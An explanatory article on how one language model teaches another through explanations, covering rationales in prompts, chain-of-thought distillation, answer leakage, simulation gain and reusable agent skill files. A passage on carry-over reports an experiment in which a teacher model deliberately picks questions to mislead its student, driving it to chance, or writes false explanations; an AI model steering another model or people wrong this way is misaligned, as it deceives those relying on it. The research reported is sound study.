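# How AI systems teach one another through explanations

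## What does it mean for one AI system to teach another by explaining?

A language model can write out how to solve a problem, and a second language model can use that text to solve other problems. Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. An explanation is any text the teacher writes to show why an answer is correct or how to reach it. A short explanation for a single question and its answer is usually called a rationale.

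The main practical reason to have one model teach another is cost. Large models tend to reason better than small ones but are more expensive to run, so developers want small models with some of the large ones' skill. Research on explainable AI gives another reason. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) count the ability to teach other agents among the hallmarks of an explainable system. How well the word "teaching" fits depends on what changes in the student, which depends on how a language model produces text.

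### Writing one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program then picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each new token therefore depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far.

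It can help a model to write out steps before it answers. When users asked which is larger, 8.9 or 8.10, earlier systems such as GPT-4 sometimes got it wrong if they answered immediately. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) gives a text that avoids the mistake by writing 8.9 as 8.90, comparing the two numbers digit by digit, and noting that 9 is larger than 1 in the tenths place. After those lines, the correct answer is an easy continuation. Such step-by-step text before an answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A teacher's trace can serve as an explanation for a student. Whether the trace is faithful, meaning how accurately it reports what produced the teacher's answer, is a separate question.

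### Two routes into the student

The simpler method is to put the explanation in the student's prompt. This doesn't change the student's weights, the numbers that are set by training and determine the model's behaviour. Jurafsky and Martin point out that only the context and the network's temporary internal activity differ, so the student loses whatever it gained once the prompt is gone. The explanation may be about the question the student has to answer, or it may be part of a few worked examples of other questions that come before it.

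The other route is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, set out the usual procedure. The teacher writes a rationale r and an answer y for each training question x. The developers keep only the cases in which the teacher's answer is correct, and then adjust the student's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

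> L = −Σ log P(r, y | x)

Here P is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's rationale and answer, given only the question. Lowering L makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. After training, the student doesn't need the teacher's help, because it writes its own rationale before each answer. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation, and the methods that use explanations vary a good deal.

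The same information can affect a model differently depending on whether it is supplied in the prompt or through fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested both methods with information the models could not have known from earlier training. In some cases the models generalised better from the prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) had models learn artificial languages from example strings. Most models did better with fine-tuning when the test strings followed the same grammar as the examples. Neither experiment was specifically about explanations, but together they make it risky to assume that a finding about one method applies to the other.

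### Answers, probabilities and explanations

At a minimum, a teacher gives its answer. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) describes training on only questions and labels as the minimum possible supervision, and contrasts it with how a person learns from someone who also explains.

A teacher can also pass on the probabilities it gives to all the possible answers, including the wrong ones. This is the classic form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* for networks that classify images and sounds. Such a network might give a picture of a BMW a very small probability of showing a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of showing a carrot. These probabilities show which categories the network treats as similar, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

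A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one category, which leaves the others too small to influence the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flatten the distribution. The network produces a raw score z for each category, and they divide the scores by a "temperature" τ before turning them into probabilities:

> qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The student then learns to match these softened probabilities at the same temperature. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6%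 of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

Training one language model to match another's output probabilities is often impractical today. Kajitsuka and colleagues note that the owners of commercial models often do not release these probabilities, and that models from different families divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities cannot be matched directly. A model can still learn from the text another model writes, which can include explanations.

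According to *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, an explanation could give the student information that it doesn't already know and can't find in the question. It could also specify the task more precisely, which helps to separate good solutions from bad ones that happen to fit the examples.

Altabaa and colleagues put a number on the second. In their theory the student chooses among candidate rules. A wrong rule that gives wrong answers on a fraction ε of questions will survive about 1/ε examples before one exposes it, and a student that sees only answers needs roughly d/ε examples in total, where d measures the size of the set of candidates. If the student also sees the intermediate steps, it can reject a rule whose steps differ even when the final answer happens to match. The requirement then falls to roughly d/I(ε), where I(ε) is the smallest value of

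> −log P[the rule matches the true one in both steps and answer]

among all rules that answer wrongly on more than ε of the questions. To take invented numbers, suppose the hardest rule to exclude gives a different answer on 1 question in 100, but different steps or a different answer on half of them. Then ε is 0.01 and I(ε) is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. One example with its steps is worth about 69 examples without.

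Altabaa and colleagues found larger gains in their simulations. The task was to learn a small abstract machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it, and the "explanation" was the exact series of internal states the machine went through. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that students given explanations would need about 600 times fewer examples, and the simulated students needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer. Conditions were close to ideal, because the steps were a complete and correct record of the computation and the true rule was among the student's candidates. A rationale in ordinary prose isn't guaranteed to meet these conditions. The researchers also construct a case in which the student can reproduce the answers but not the steps. In that case, a student that tries to fit both has no guarantee of learning anything, while one that ignores the steps learns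 normally.

### Two yardsticks: task gain and simulation gain

A student may get better at the task or at giving the answers its teacher would give. Researchers have used explanations to measure both, and Saha and colleagues carefully distinguish the two.

Let y be the correct answer to a question x and T(x) the teacher's answer. Write S₁ for the student with explanations and S₀ for the same student without them. Then, over a set of test questions:

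> task gain = P[S₁(x) = y] − P[S₀(x) = y]
>
> simulation gain = P[S₁(x) = T(x)] − P[S₀(x) = T(x)]

Task gain is a difference in accuracy, while simulation gain is a difference in agreement with the teacher, whether the teacher is right or wrong. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) motivate simulation gain in *Evaluating Explanations* with the example of a graduate admissions committee. An applicant tries to predict the committee's future decisions by studying past applications and their outcomes. If the applicant's predictions improve when the committee adds its reasons, the reasons carried information about the committee, regardless of whether it admits the right people.

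When the teacher answers a question correctly, the student is right exactly when it matches the teacher. The student's gain in accuracy and its gain in agreement with the teacher can therefore differ only because of questions the teacher gets wrong, and by at most twice the share of those questions. If the teacher errs 2% of the time, the gains differ by at most 4 percentage points and the choice of measure hardly matters, but with a poor teacher it can reverse the conclusion about whether the explanations helped.

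In an invented example, a teacher works out every sum from left to right, ignoring the rule that multiplication comes before addition. For 2 + 3 × 4 it writes "2 plus 3 is 5, and 5 times 4 is 20", when the correct answer is 14. On a test of ten sums, the teacher is right on the four where the order makes no difference and wrong on the other six. The student on its own gets those four right and three of the other six, and on one of the six it happens to make the teacher's mistake. After reading the teacher's explanations of some practice sums, the student works from left to right on five of the six and gets only one of them right.

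| Ten test sums (invented) | Correct answers | Answers that match the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Student without explanations | 7 | 5 |
| Student with explanations | 5 | 9 |

The simulation gain is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, and the task gain is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The explanations were very informative about the teacher but made the student worse at arithmetic. They would still be useful to someone who wants to know how the teacher behaves, and researchers have mostly used simulation gain for that purpose.

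### What a fair test has to rule out

Both gains compare a student that has explanations with one that does not, and much depends on what the second student gets instead.

The comparison model should at least get the answers. Worked examples help a model even without explanations, and Jurafsky and Martin think this is mainly because they show what the task is and what form the output should take; examples with wrong answers can help too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) provides a case where this control changes the conclusion. In the e-SNLI task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four models averaged 59.3% with no examples, 70.1% with six examples that included explanations by GPT-4o-mini, and 72.4% with six examples that gave only answers. The explanations therefore lowered the average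 by about 2 points, although comparing only with the no-example score would have suggested a gain of almost 11. On several other tasks in the study, examples with explanations did better than examples with only answers.

For a student that learns by fine-tuning, the comparison should also include the student before any training. Kajitsuka and colleagues added this baseline to an earlier experiment on five mathematics benchmarks and found that training on the teacher's rationales had lowered the student's score in most configurations. The earlier experiment could not reveal this loss because it compared trained students only with one another.

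Another control has the student use explanations it wrote itself. If these help as much as the teacher's, the benefit comes from having some reasoning in the text, not from anything the teacher added. Saha and colleagues include this control in their main experiment, where a student that gets no help writes its own explanation before it answers. But a teacher that sees the correct answer while writing has an advantage over a student that does not, so Dhaini and colleagues gave the correct answer to both.

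Then there is answer leakage, where an explanation helps only because it states the answer or gives it away. Suppose the question is what 17 × 6 comes to:

The explanation "17 times 6 equals 102, so the answer is 102" leaks the answer, while "Split 17 into 10 and 7, multiply each by 6, and add the results" does not.

A student that reads the leaking line can copy the number without multiplying, and its score will rise as if it had learned something. Leakage can also be less obvious. Pruthi and colleagues describe explanations that highlight the first word of a text whenever the teacher's output is 0 and the second word whenever it is 1, so the position of the highlight reveals the output.

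In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) test for leakage by hiding the question and checking whether a model can predict the teacher's answer from the explanation alone. By this test, even among explanations written by people, about 85% leak in one commonsense dataset and about 97% in e-SNLI. Discarding them all would leave very little to study, and the researchers do not consider a leaking explanation necessarily bad. They compute the simulation gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two with equal weight so that the larger leaking group does not dominate.

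Other researchers change what the student sees. Pruthi and colleagues give the student explanations during training but not during the test. An explanation that merely encodes the answer is then useless, because the student already has the answer in training and gets no explanation to decode in the test. Saha and colleagues let the student read explanations during the test, but they show only the first step for school mathematics problems, where the steps lead directly to the result.

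The last thing to rule out is that an explanation helps only because it adds text. A model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can draw on what the network computed at earlier ones, so any extra text between the question and the answer gives the model more room to compute, even if the text is meaningless. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted strings of spaces, full stops, dashes and similar filler just before the model had to answer. Accuracy rose by as much as 12.4 percentage points in the smallest model they tried (1.7 billion parameters) and by much less in larger ones. Beyond 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost all cases. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports the effect in much larger models as well. On questions that require recalling two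 facts and adding them, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%.

A gain of 8 or 12 points is as large as many of the gains that researchers credit to explanations. To control for length, researchers can give the student equally long irrelevant text or an explanation of a different question, as Dhaini and colleagues did. In *Reading Between the Dots*, filler placed before the question gave no benefit, so length is more of a concern for an explanation of the current question than for worked examples that precede it. Length is also a concern in fine-tuning, because a student trained on rationales writes more before each answer than one trained on answers alone, and some of its advantage may come from the extra text.

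## Does a model do better after reading another model's explanation?

A student model usually does better after reading a teacher model's explanation if the teacher is better at the task. When the teacher is worse, its explanations tend to lower the student's score. In most of the experiments behind these two findings, the teacher explains the question the student has to answer. Writing general lessons that help with new problems is harder, and the results are more mixed. In all of these experiments, the explanation is in the student's prompt, and the student is not fine-tuned.

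### Explaining the question at hand

Saha and colleagues ran the founding study, using Flan-T5 and LLaMA models with between 780 million and 65 billion parameters. Newer models have long surpassed these, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still study much the same questions. The answers were not obvious at the time. *FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) cites a systematic test from 2022 in which explanations in the prompt improved results only marginally, even for a model with 280 billion parameters.

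The main task was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a snowy owl could survive in the Sonoran Desert. Answering them requires several facts. When a student model got help, it read the teacher's explanation and only had to give the answer, instead of writing its own explanation first.

| Student | Teacher | Student alone | Student with teacher's explanations | Teacher alone |
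|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 58.5% | 63.0% | 68.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | 61.1% | 69.4% | 77.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Flan-T5-Large | 68.1% | 61.9% | 58.5% |
| LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-7B | 77.6% | 69.1% | 61.1% |

In every pair, the student's score moved roughly half to two thirds of the way towards the teacher's, whether up or down. The small students improved much more with explanations written by people, scoring 82.0% and 81.2%. On school mathematics problems, where the teacher gave only the first step, LLaMA-7B's score rose from 9.6% to 12.3% when the teacher was a larger LLaMA model and to 21.1% when the teacher was a person.

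### Choosing what to explain

Explaining takes effort, so Saha and colleagues gave the teacher a budget, meaning a share of the questions that it was allowed to explain. With a budget of 20% spent on random questions, Flan-T5-Large reached 60.4%. To spend it better, the teacher estimates in advance how much its explanation of each question x would help:

> U(x) = P̂[S₁(x) = y] − P̂[S₀(x) = y]

The symbols are the same as for task gain, with hats marking the teacher's estimates. U, the expected utility of intervening, is the task gain predicted for a single question. To predict it, the teacher reads a few examples of how the student answered earlier questions with each kind of explanation, then answers the new question as the student would. The estimate is the probability the teacher gives to the correct answer.

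Suppose the teacher estimates that the student has a 0.3 chance of being right alone and a 0.8 chance with an explanation. The expected utility of explaining is the difference, 0.5, so the question is worth explaining. If the chances are 0.9 alone and 0.6 with an explanation, explaining would do harm, and the teacher should let the student answer alone.

With this method and a budget of 20%, the student reached 67.8%. It scored only 63.0% when it read an explanation of every question, because a fallible teacher that explains everything also causes the student to miss some questions it would have got right. The best result was about 71%, at a budget of 40%. Ranking the questions by the teacher's confidence was nearly useless (58.7% at a budget of 20%), since that confidence is a poor guide to what the student needs. When the questions were chosen carefully, even the weaker model could help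 the stronger one. Flan-T5-XL rose from 68.1% to 70.9% when Flan-T5-Large explained a fifth of the questions.

However, these results depend on an answer key. A teacher with access to the correct answers can withhold explanations that would lead the student to a wrong answer. When the teacher had to treat its own answers as correct, Flan-T5-Large reached only 62.3% at the 20% budget, about 2 points better than with random selection. The key made much less difference when the stronger LLaMA-65B was the teacher. Its student scored 66.2% without the key and 66.5% with it, compared with 62.3% for random selection.

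Saha and colleagues also tried to fit the explanations to the student by showing the teacher human explanations that had turned this student's wrong answers into right ones. One test question was whether Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania. The ordinary explanation was that she is an American actress and the university is a private Ivy League institution, and the student answered no. The personalised explanation was that she had attended Princeton, and the student answered yes. At a budget of 20%, personalising raised the Flan student's accuracy from 67.8% to 69.3% and the LLaMA student's from 66.5% to 69.0%. For the LLaMA pair the p-value was 0.09, which means that a difference this large would appear about 9% of the time even if personalising had no effect. It is also debatable how personal the explanations were, because the fact about Princeton is more relevant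 to the question and would probably help any reader.

### Carry-over and misleading explanations

Saha and colleagues tested whether a teacher model's explanations help a student model answer questions the teacher hasn't explained. They had LLaMA-65B explain two questions in each of five rounds and added the explained questions to LLaMA-7B's prompt as worked examples. LLaMA-7B then answered other questions without help. Its accuracy rose from about 55% after the first round to 61.6% after the fifth. With the same number of examples but no explanations, it ended at 57.9%, almost 4 points lower. With explanations it had written itself, it fell to 53.9%. The benefit of the teacher's explanations over answers alone is modest, and it may not appear everywhere, since Dhaini and colleagues got mixed results with worked examples.

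The last experiment tested teachers that harm their students. In one version, the teacher reversed its ranking and explained the questions where it expected to hurt the student most. At a budget of 60%, the student's accuracy fell to 50.8%, no better than guessing. The explanations themselves were ordinary ones the teacher had written to solve the task.

In the other version, the teacher gave false explanations. The researchers altered human explanations to say, for example, that strawberries grow high up on trees, and used them to prompt the teacher to write similar ones. The student scored at most about 3 points lower than with honest explanations and still did better than with no help, partly because the teacher kept choosing questions where it expected its help to be useful. The study's most alarming result, the fall to chance level, came from the choice of questions and didn't require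 false statements.

### Copying the answer from a trace

Current reasoning models write far longer traces than these explanations, and a trace usually states the answer before it ends, so answer leakage is a greater risk.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, measured how much of the benefit comes from copying. They used three teachers and four weaker students, cut each reasoning trace into ten parts, and showed the student the first part, then the first two, and so on. The student had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue the reasoning first in the other.

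On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, the students solved 16% to 46% on their own, and the teachers solved 70% to 84%. With the complete trace, the students came within half a percentage point of their teachers on average. When the students had to answer immediately, this improvement was mostly due to answer leakage. In 94.5% of the cases where such a student reached the correct answer, it did so only after the trace had stated it.

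When the students could keep reasoning, however, in 88.1% of the cases they first became correct before the answer appeared. This figure overstates the teacher's contribution, because the students could solve some of the problems without help, but accuracy generally rose as they saw more of the trace.

A trace can also leak the answer piece by piece, as it does in ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues. On average, students that had to answer at once first got the whole grid right after seeing 83% of the correct entries, compared with 38% for students that could continue reasoning. A partial trace can therefore work as a real explanation if the student can keep reasoning from it.

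The same issue affects attempts to shorten traces so that cheap models can use them. *CoT-X* (2025) describes a method that scores the parts of a trace for importance and keeps the best ones within a fixed number of tokens. On 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, this beat cutting the trace off at the same length by up to 40.5%. But much of the advantage could come from letting the student see the conclusion. At the tightest limit, 64 tokens, the method keeps the conclusion and the key evidence, while cutting off a long trace leaves only its beginning. The more useful finding is that, across 64 combinations of teacher and student, traces transferred most reliably between models of the same family.

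### Swapping traces among five models

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tried to remove all leakage. They replaced the traces of five reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with traces from other models. Before the swap, a separate model deleted every sentence that stated the answer and left the rest unchanged. The main test used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, each asking for a clinical value based on a patient's notes.

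Deleting the answers mattered most for the weakest student, Nemotron, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It scored about 14% with its own trace, 39% with GPT-OSS-20B's complete trace and 26% with that trace after the answers were deleted, so about half of its apparent gain came from leaked answers.

Pal and colleagues were mainly interested in consistency, which is how often two models give the same answer after reading the same trace. It rose from 25% to as much as 66% on the medical calculations. In a second test, models had to work out the rule behind five pairs of inputs and outputs, and consistency rose from 54% to 62%. Consistency is related to simulation gain, but it also counts agreement between two readers when neither wrote the trace. Models often gave the same wrong answer, even when that answer appeared nowhere in the text.

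The table below lists their accuracy figures for each student. The answers were removed from all of the traces, and the last column is for a trace that several models wrote together.

| Student (correct answers on MedCalc-Bench) | No trace | Own trace | Nemotron's trace | GPT-OSS-20B's trace | Joint trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (1.5B) | 10% | 14% | 14% | 26% | 39% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18% | 24% | 15% | 44% | 37% |
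| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 43% | 24% | 43% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 38% | 30% | 40% | 41% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 41% | 34% | 44% | 40% |

With 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance, but the large ones are clear. Reading Nemotron's trace lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 45% to 24%, so a current model doesn't reliably detect when the reasoning it reads is worse than its own. Reading GPT-OSS-20B's trace raised OpenThinker-7B's score from 24% to 44%. Saha and colleagues found the same pattern in much older models, with the reader's performance moving towards the writer's.

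One remedy is to have several models write the explanation together, one sentence at a time. Two "generator" models each propose three candidate sentences of up to 15 tokens. A third model, the evaluator, picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose tokens it rates as most probable on average, given the text so far. The generators then continue from the chosen sentence, and the process repeats until one of them ends the explanation or it reaches a length limit. This is meant to make the explanation less dependent on one model's quirks, since a different model must also rate each sentence as relatively probable.

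In the ensemble shown in the table, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B proposed the sentences and GPT-OSS-20B chose among them. Ensembles raised consistency more than the other ways of producing a trace, but they had little effect on overall accuracy. Students averaged 38% to 40% with them, compared with 39% with GPT-OSS-20B's trace. The weakest student did benefit, scoring above the 34% that was its best with any single model's trace.

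Pal and colleagues also trained two small models on medical calculations by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and then gave their new traces to the five students. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's own accuracy rose from 12% to 45%, the students' accuracy from 25% to 44%, and the students' consistency from 25% to 46%. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model made its traces more persuasive but no more useful to the students, whose consistency rose from 11% to 39% while their accuracy barely changed, from 30% to 29%.

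Some evidence suggests that people prefer the traces that make models agree. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated four kinds of trace for clarity, ease of following and their own confidence that they had understood. Ratings rose with consistency, and less strongly with accuracy. However, the researchers found GPT-OSS-20B's traces clearly harder to follow than DAPO-Qwen-32B's, although the two had helped other models about equally. Four kinds of trace are too few to establish a correlation, and the researchers only judged the traces and didn't have to calculate anything themselves.

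### Reusing a solution on the same task

In the experiments so far, the teacher nearly always explained the question that the student then had to answer. A company that runs many similar tasks would benefit more if a strong model could write its lessons down once for cheaper models to reuse. Much of the work on this concerns agents, which are language models combined with a program that carries out their actions, such as running code or editing files. The lessons go into a "skill", a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that the agent can read before or during a task.

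The easiest case is repeating a task the teacher has already solved. *Learning by Doing* (2026), a paper about a commercial product, Zep Agent Skills, describes a stronger model that solves a task once and a cheaper model that repeats it using the resulting skill. A verifier first confirms that the solution worked. In each setting of one benchmark of office tasks, skills helped on 73 to 94 tasks and hurt on 14 to 32. Some losses came from merging two similar procedures with opposite rules, which can leave the wrong rule in the file. Skills also added little when the agent could already perform the procedure.

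Repeating a solved task doesn't show whether a lesson is general. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) describes a stricter test. The teacher develops a skill on training tasks, the researchers freeze it, and the student then uses it on different tasks of the same kind. These tasks must not have been used to edit or choose the skill.

### General lessons from one model to another

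Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, carried out a test of this kind with five models. Each teacher started with an empty skill file and attempted a set of training tasks. It then recorded recurring mistakes and successful strategies in a set of notes, and used the notes to propose a change to the file. A program kept the change only if the teacher's score on separate validation tasks improved. After several rounds, the researchers put the finished file into other models' prompts and tested them on new tasks. These are the results for spreadsheet tasks:

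| Student (score on new spreadsheet tasks) | No skill | Skill by Qwen-3.5-4B | Skill by Qwen-3.6-27B | Skill by Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% (own) | 33.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% (own) | 76.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3% | 37.1% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5% | 18.1% | 63.4% | 76.6% (own) |

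Lessons from the two stronger teachers helped every student, usually by more than 10 points. Lessons from the smallest teacher were close to useless for the mid-sized Qwen models and harmed the strongest students. Tang and colleagues examined why Gemini-3.5-Flash did so badly with these lessons and found that the small model had written down workarounds for its own weaknesses, such as keeping Python commands to a single line. These rules stopped Gemini from writing the complete scripts it would otherwise have used. The lessons also required so many separate checks that Gemini sometimes ran out of permitted steps before finishing.

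On a mathematics benchmark, the same small teacher's file raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 33.9% to 73.1%, while the file Gemma developed for itself raised it only to 56.7%. The teacher has only 4 billion parameters, so its file probably helped by giving good advice on how to approach this benchmark's questions rather than by teaching Gemma any mathematics. A small model can discover such advice by trial and error as well as a large one can. In a test of searching long documents, the small model's skill file lowered its own score slightly, from 30.2% to 28.5%, but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model had found a sound search procedure but tended to lose track of it partway through a long document. A teacher can therefore discover a useful procedure without being able to follow it reliably.

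Gains of this size are not typical. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five teachers, six students and five kinds of task, using a much simpler method to write the skills. The student attempted half of the tasks, the teacher wrote one skill from the record of those attempts, and the student then attempted the other half with the skill in its prompt. The student did better in 75% of the 150 combinations and worse in most of the rest. The average gain works out at about 2.3 percentage points. On simulated household tasks, 47% of the skills made the student do worse, compared with 13% on spreadsheets and software repairs.

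The best problem-solvers were again not the best teachers. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 had the highest score of all six students without help, but its skills gave students the smallest average gain. Skills from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a light model that solved only 25% of the tasks itself, gave the largest gain. Its skill raised GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points, while the skill GPT-5.4 wrote for itself raised it by 4.3 points.

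In these combinations, each skill came from the student's own attempts, so every student got a different text. Huang and colleagues therefore also gave a single skill to all six students. When the skill came from GPT-5.4's attempts, all six gained between 1.8 and 9.5 points. A skill that the same teacher wrote from the attempts of the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points. This fits what happened to Gemini in the *WikiSkill* experiment, where the lessons also came from a weak model's experience. The effects are also hard to attribute merely to having extra text in the prompt, since the same text affected different students very differently.

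Several smaller comparisons point the same way:

- *SkillCommit* (2026) reports that skills by two larger models raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by an average of 26.3 and 20.8 points over four tasks.
- In *SkillGen* (2026), 70% of 120 transfers between different models did no harm, and 42% brought more than 5 points. The first figure is flattering, because it includes skills that the method had already rejected and replaced with empty ones.
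- For *OpenSkill* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write skills by three different methods and gave them unchanged to four weaker models. Two of the methods helped, and the skills from the other left the students worse off than no skill.

### Which lessons help

A good lesson can be hard to recognise by reading it. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 151 pairs of skills and pick the one that would help more. It was right 46.4% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When the two skills differed in effect by 5 points or more, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so the skill it picked was usually the less helpful one. Rewriting a skill as a numbered list, a checklist or continuous prose made no measurable difference to its effect.

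The useful skills had more specific content. One good spreadsheet skill included a warning that some programs don't calculate formulas when they open a file, and an instruction to write in the computed values instead. The weaker skill in the pair contained general advice about understanding the requirements before writing code. The researchers derived three criteria from such pairs: a skill should explain how failures happen, give specific actions, and list risky things to avoid. GPT-5.4 picked the better skill 73.8% of the time using these criteria, but it was tested on the same pairs the criteria came from. In a better test, the researchers gave the criteria to the teachers before they wrote. The skills improved in all nine combinations tried, by 1.55 points on average. When the teachers instead received conventional criteria such as clarity, completeness and tone, the average fell by 0.59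 points.

A teacher also needs something to base its lessons on. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the teacher has no experience of the task. They collected 87 practical tasks, most of which would take a specialist over an hour, and skills that human experts had prepared for them. In one condition, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. A new session of the same model then attempted the task with only those skills.

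| Agent (tasks solved) | No skills | Skills by the same model | Skills by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written lessons made all three agents worse, by 8 to 12 points, while the experts' skills improved them by 18 to 25. Li and colleagues examined individual attempts to find out why. In 10 of 12 attempts by Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened the files, so their contents couldn't have affected its result. With Claude Code, the two sessions shared a workspace, and writing the skill sometimes used up the time for the task.

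When an agent did read the skill, it sometimes followed a confidently worded mistake. One skill labelled the measurements in a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The test's designers later decided to also accept answers based on millimetres. The clearest success came from answer leakage, because the skill named the exact faulty components of the program that the agent had to repair.

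This experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much a lesson can help a student that has read it, but it does show that asking a model to write instructions is not enough. The teachers in the more successful experiments had records of real attempts and knew which had failed. In *WikiSkill*, a program also discarded every change that didn't improve the score. Huang and colleagues found that skills based only on failures were consistently the worst. Self-written skills can work under other conditions. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that Codex did better with skills it had created than with none on the 47 tasks those skills covered, although it used more tokens.

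## How is a model trained on another model's explanations?

A student model can keep the benefit of a teacher's explanations if developers fine-tune it on the ones that end in a correct answer. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) and *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022) introduced this procedure at almost the same time.

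### One problem from start to finish

One training example that Magister and colleagues show is a problem about tennis balls. Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now.

The teacher first writes a rationale and an answer. Ho and colleagues give it each question with only an instruction to think step by step. Magister and colleagues show it eight worked examples and also give it the correct answer before it writes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, giving the answer raised the share of rationales that ended correctly from 60% to 79% for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. When the researchers compared a sample of rationales, they found that most of the benefit came from PaLM repairing a missing or wrong step, rather than copying the correct answer onto the same faulty rationale.

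Suppose the teacher makes three attempts at Roger's problem (these are invented):

- "2 cans of 3 balls are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11."
- "5 + 2 + 3 = 10. The answer is 10."
- "2 + 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11."

The next step is a filter that compares only the final answers. It deletes the attempt that ends in 10 but keeps the one that contains the error 2 + 3 = 6. Ho and colleagues warn that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct rationale, especially for multiple-choice questions, where a teacher can easily pick the right option for a bad reason. The filter also shrinks the training data by removing the questions that are hard for the teacher. It reduced the GSM8K training set of Magister and colleagues from 6,725 questions to 5,337.

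The student then trains on the attempts that remain. Broken down by token, the fine-tuning loss is:

> L = −Σₜ log P(token t | question, the teacher's earlier tokens)

Suppose the student is given the question and the words "2 cans of 3 balls are" and assigns "6" a probability of 0.2. This token adds −log 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22. Every token has equal weight in the loss, so "balls" and "are" count as much as the number that decides the answer. During training, the student always continues from the teacher's words, even where it would have written something different.

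When the student later gets a new question, such as one about pencils in boxes, it writes its own rationale and then the answer.

In the experiment by Magister and colleagues, a T5 model with 11 billion parameters solved 8.1% of the GSM8K test problems after training on answers alone and 22.0% after training on PaLM's rationales. PaLM itself solved 56.9%. Many of T5's remaining errors were in arithmetic, since its score rose to 38.2% when a calculator corrected the arithmetic in its rationales. Training on rationales written by people led to a slightly lower score than training on PaLM's, at 19.9%. Saha and colleagues, by contrast, found that human explanations worked far better than a model's when placed in the prompt.

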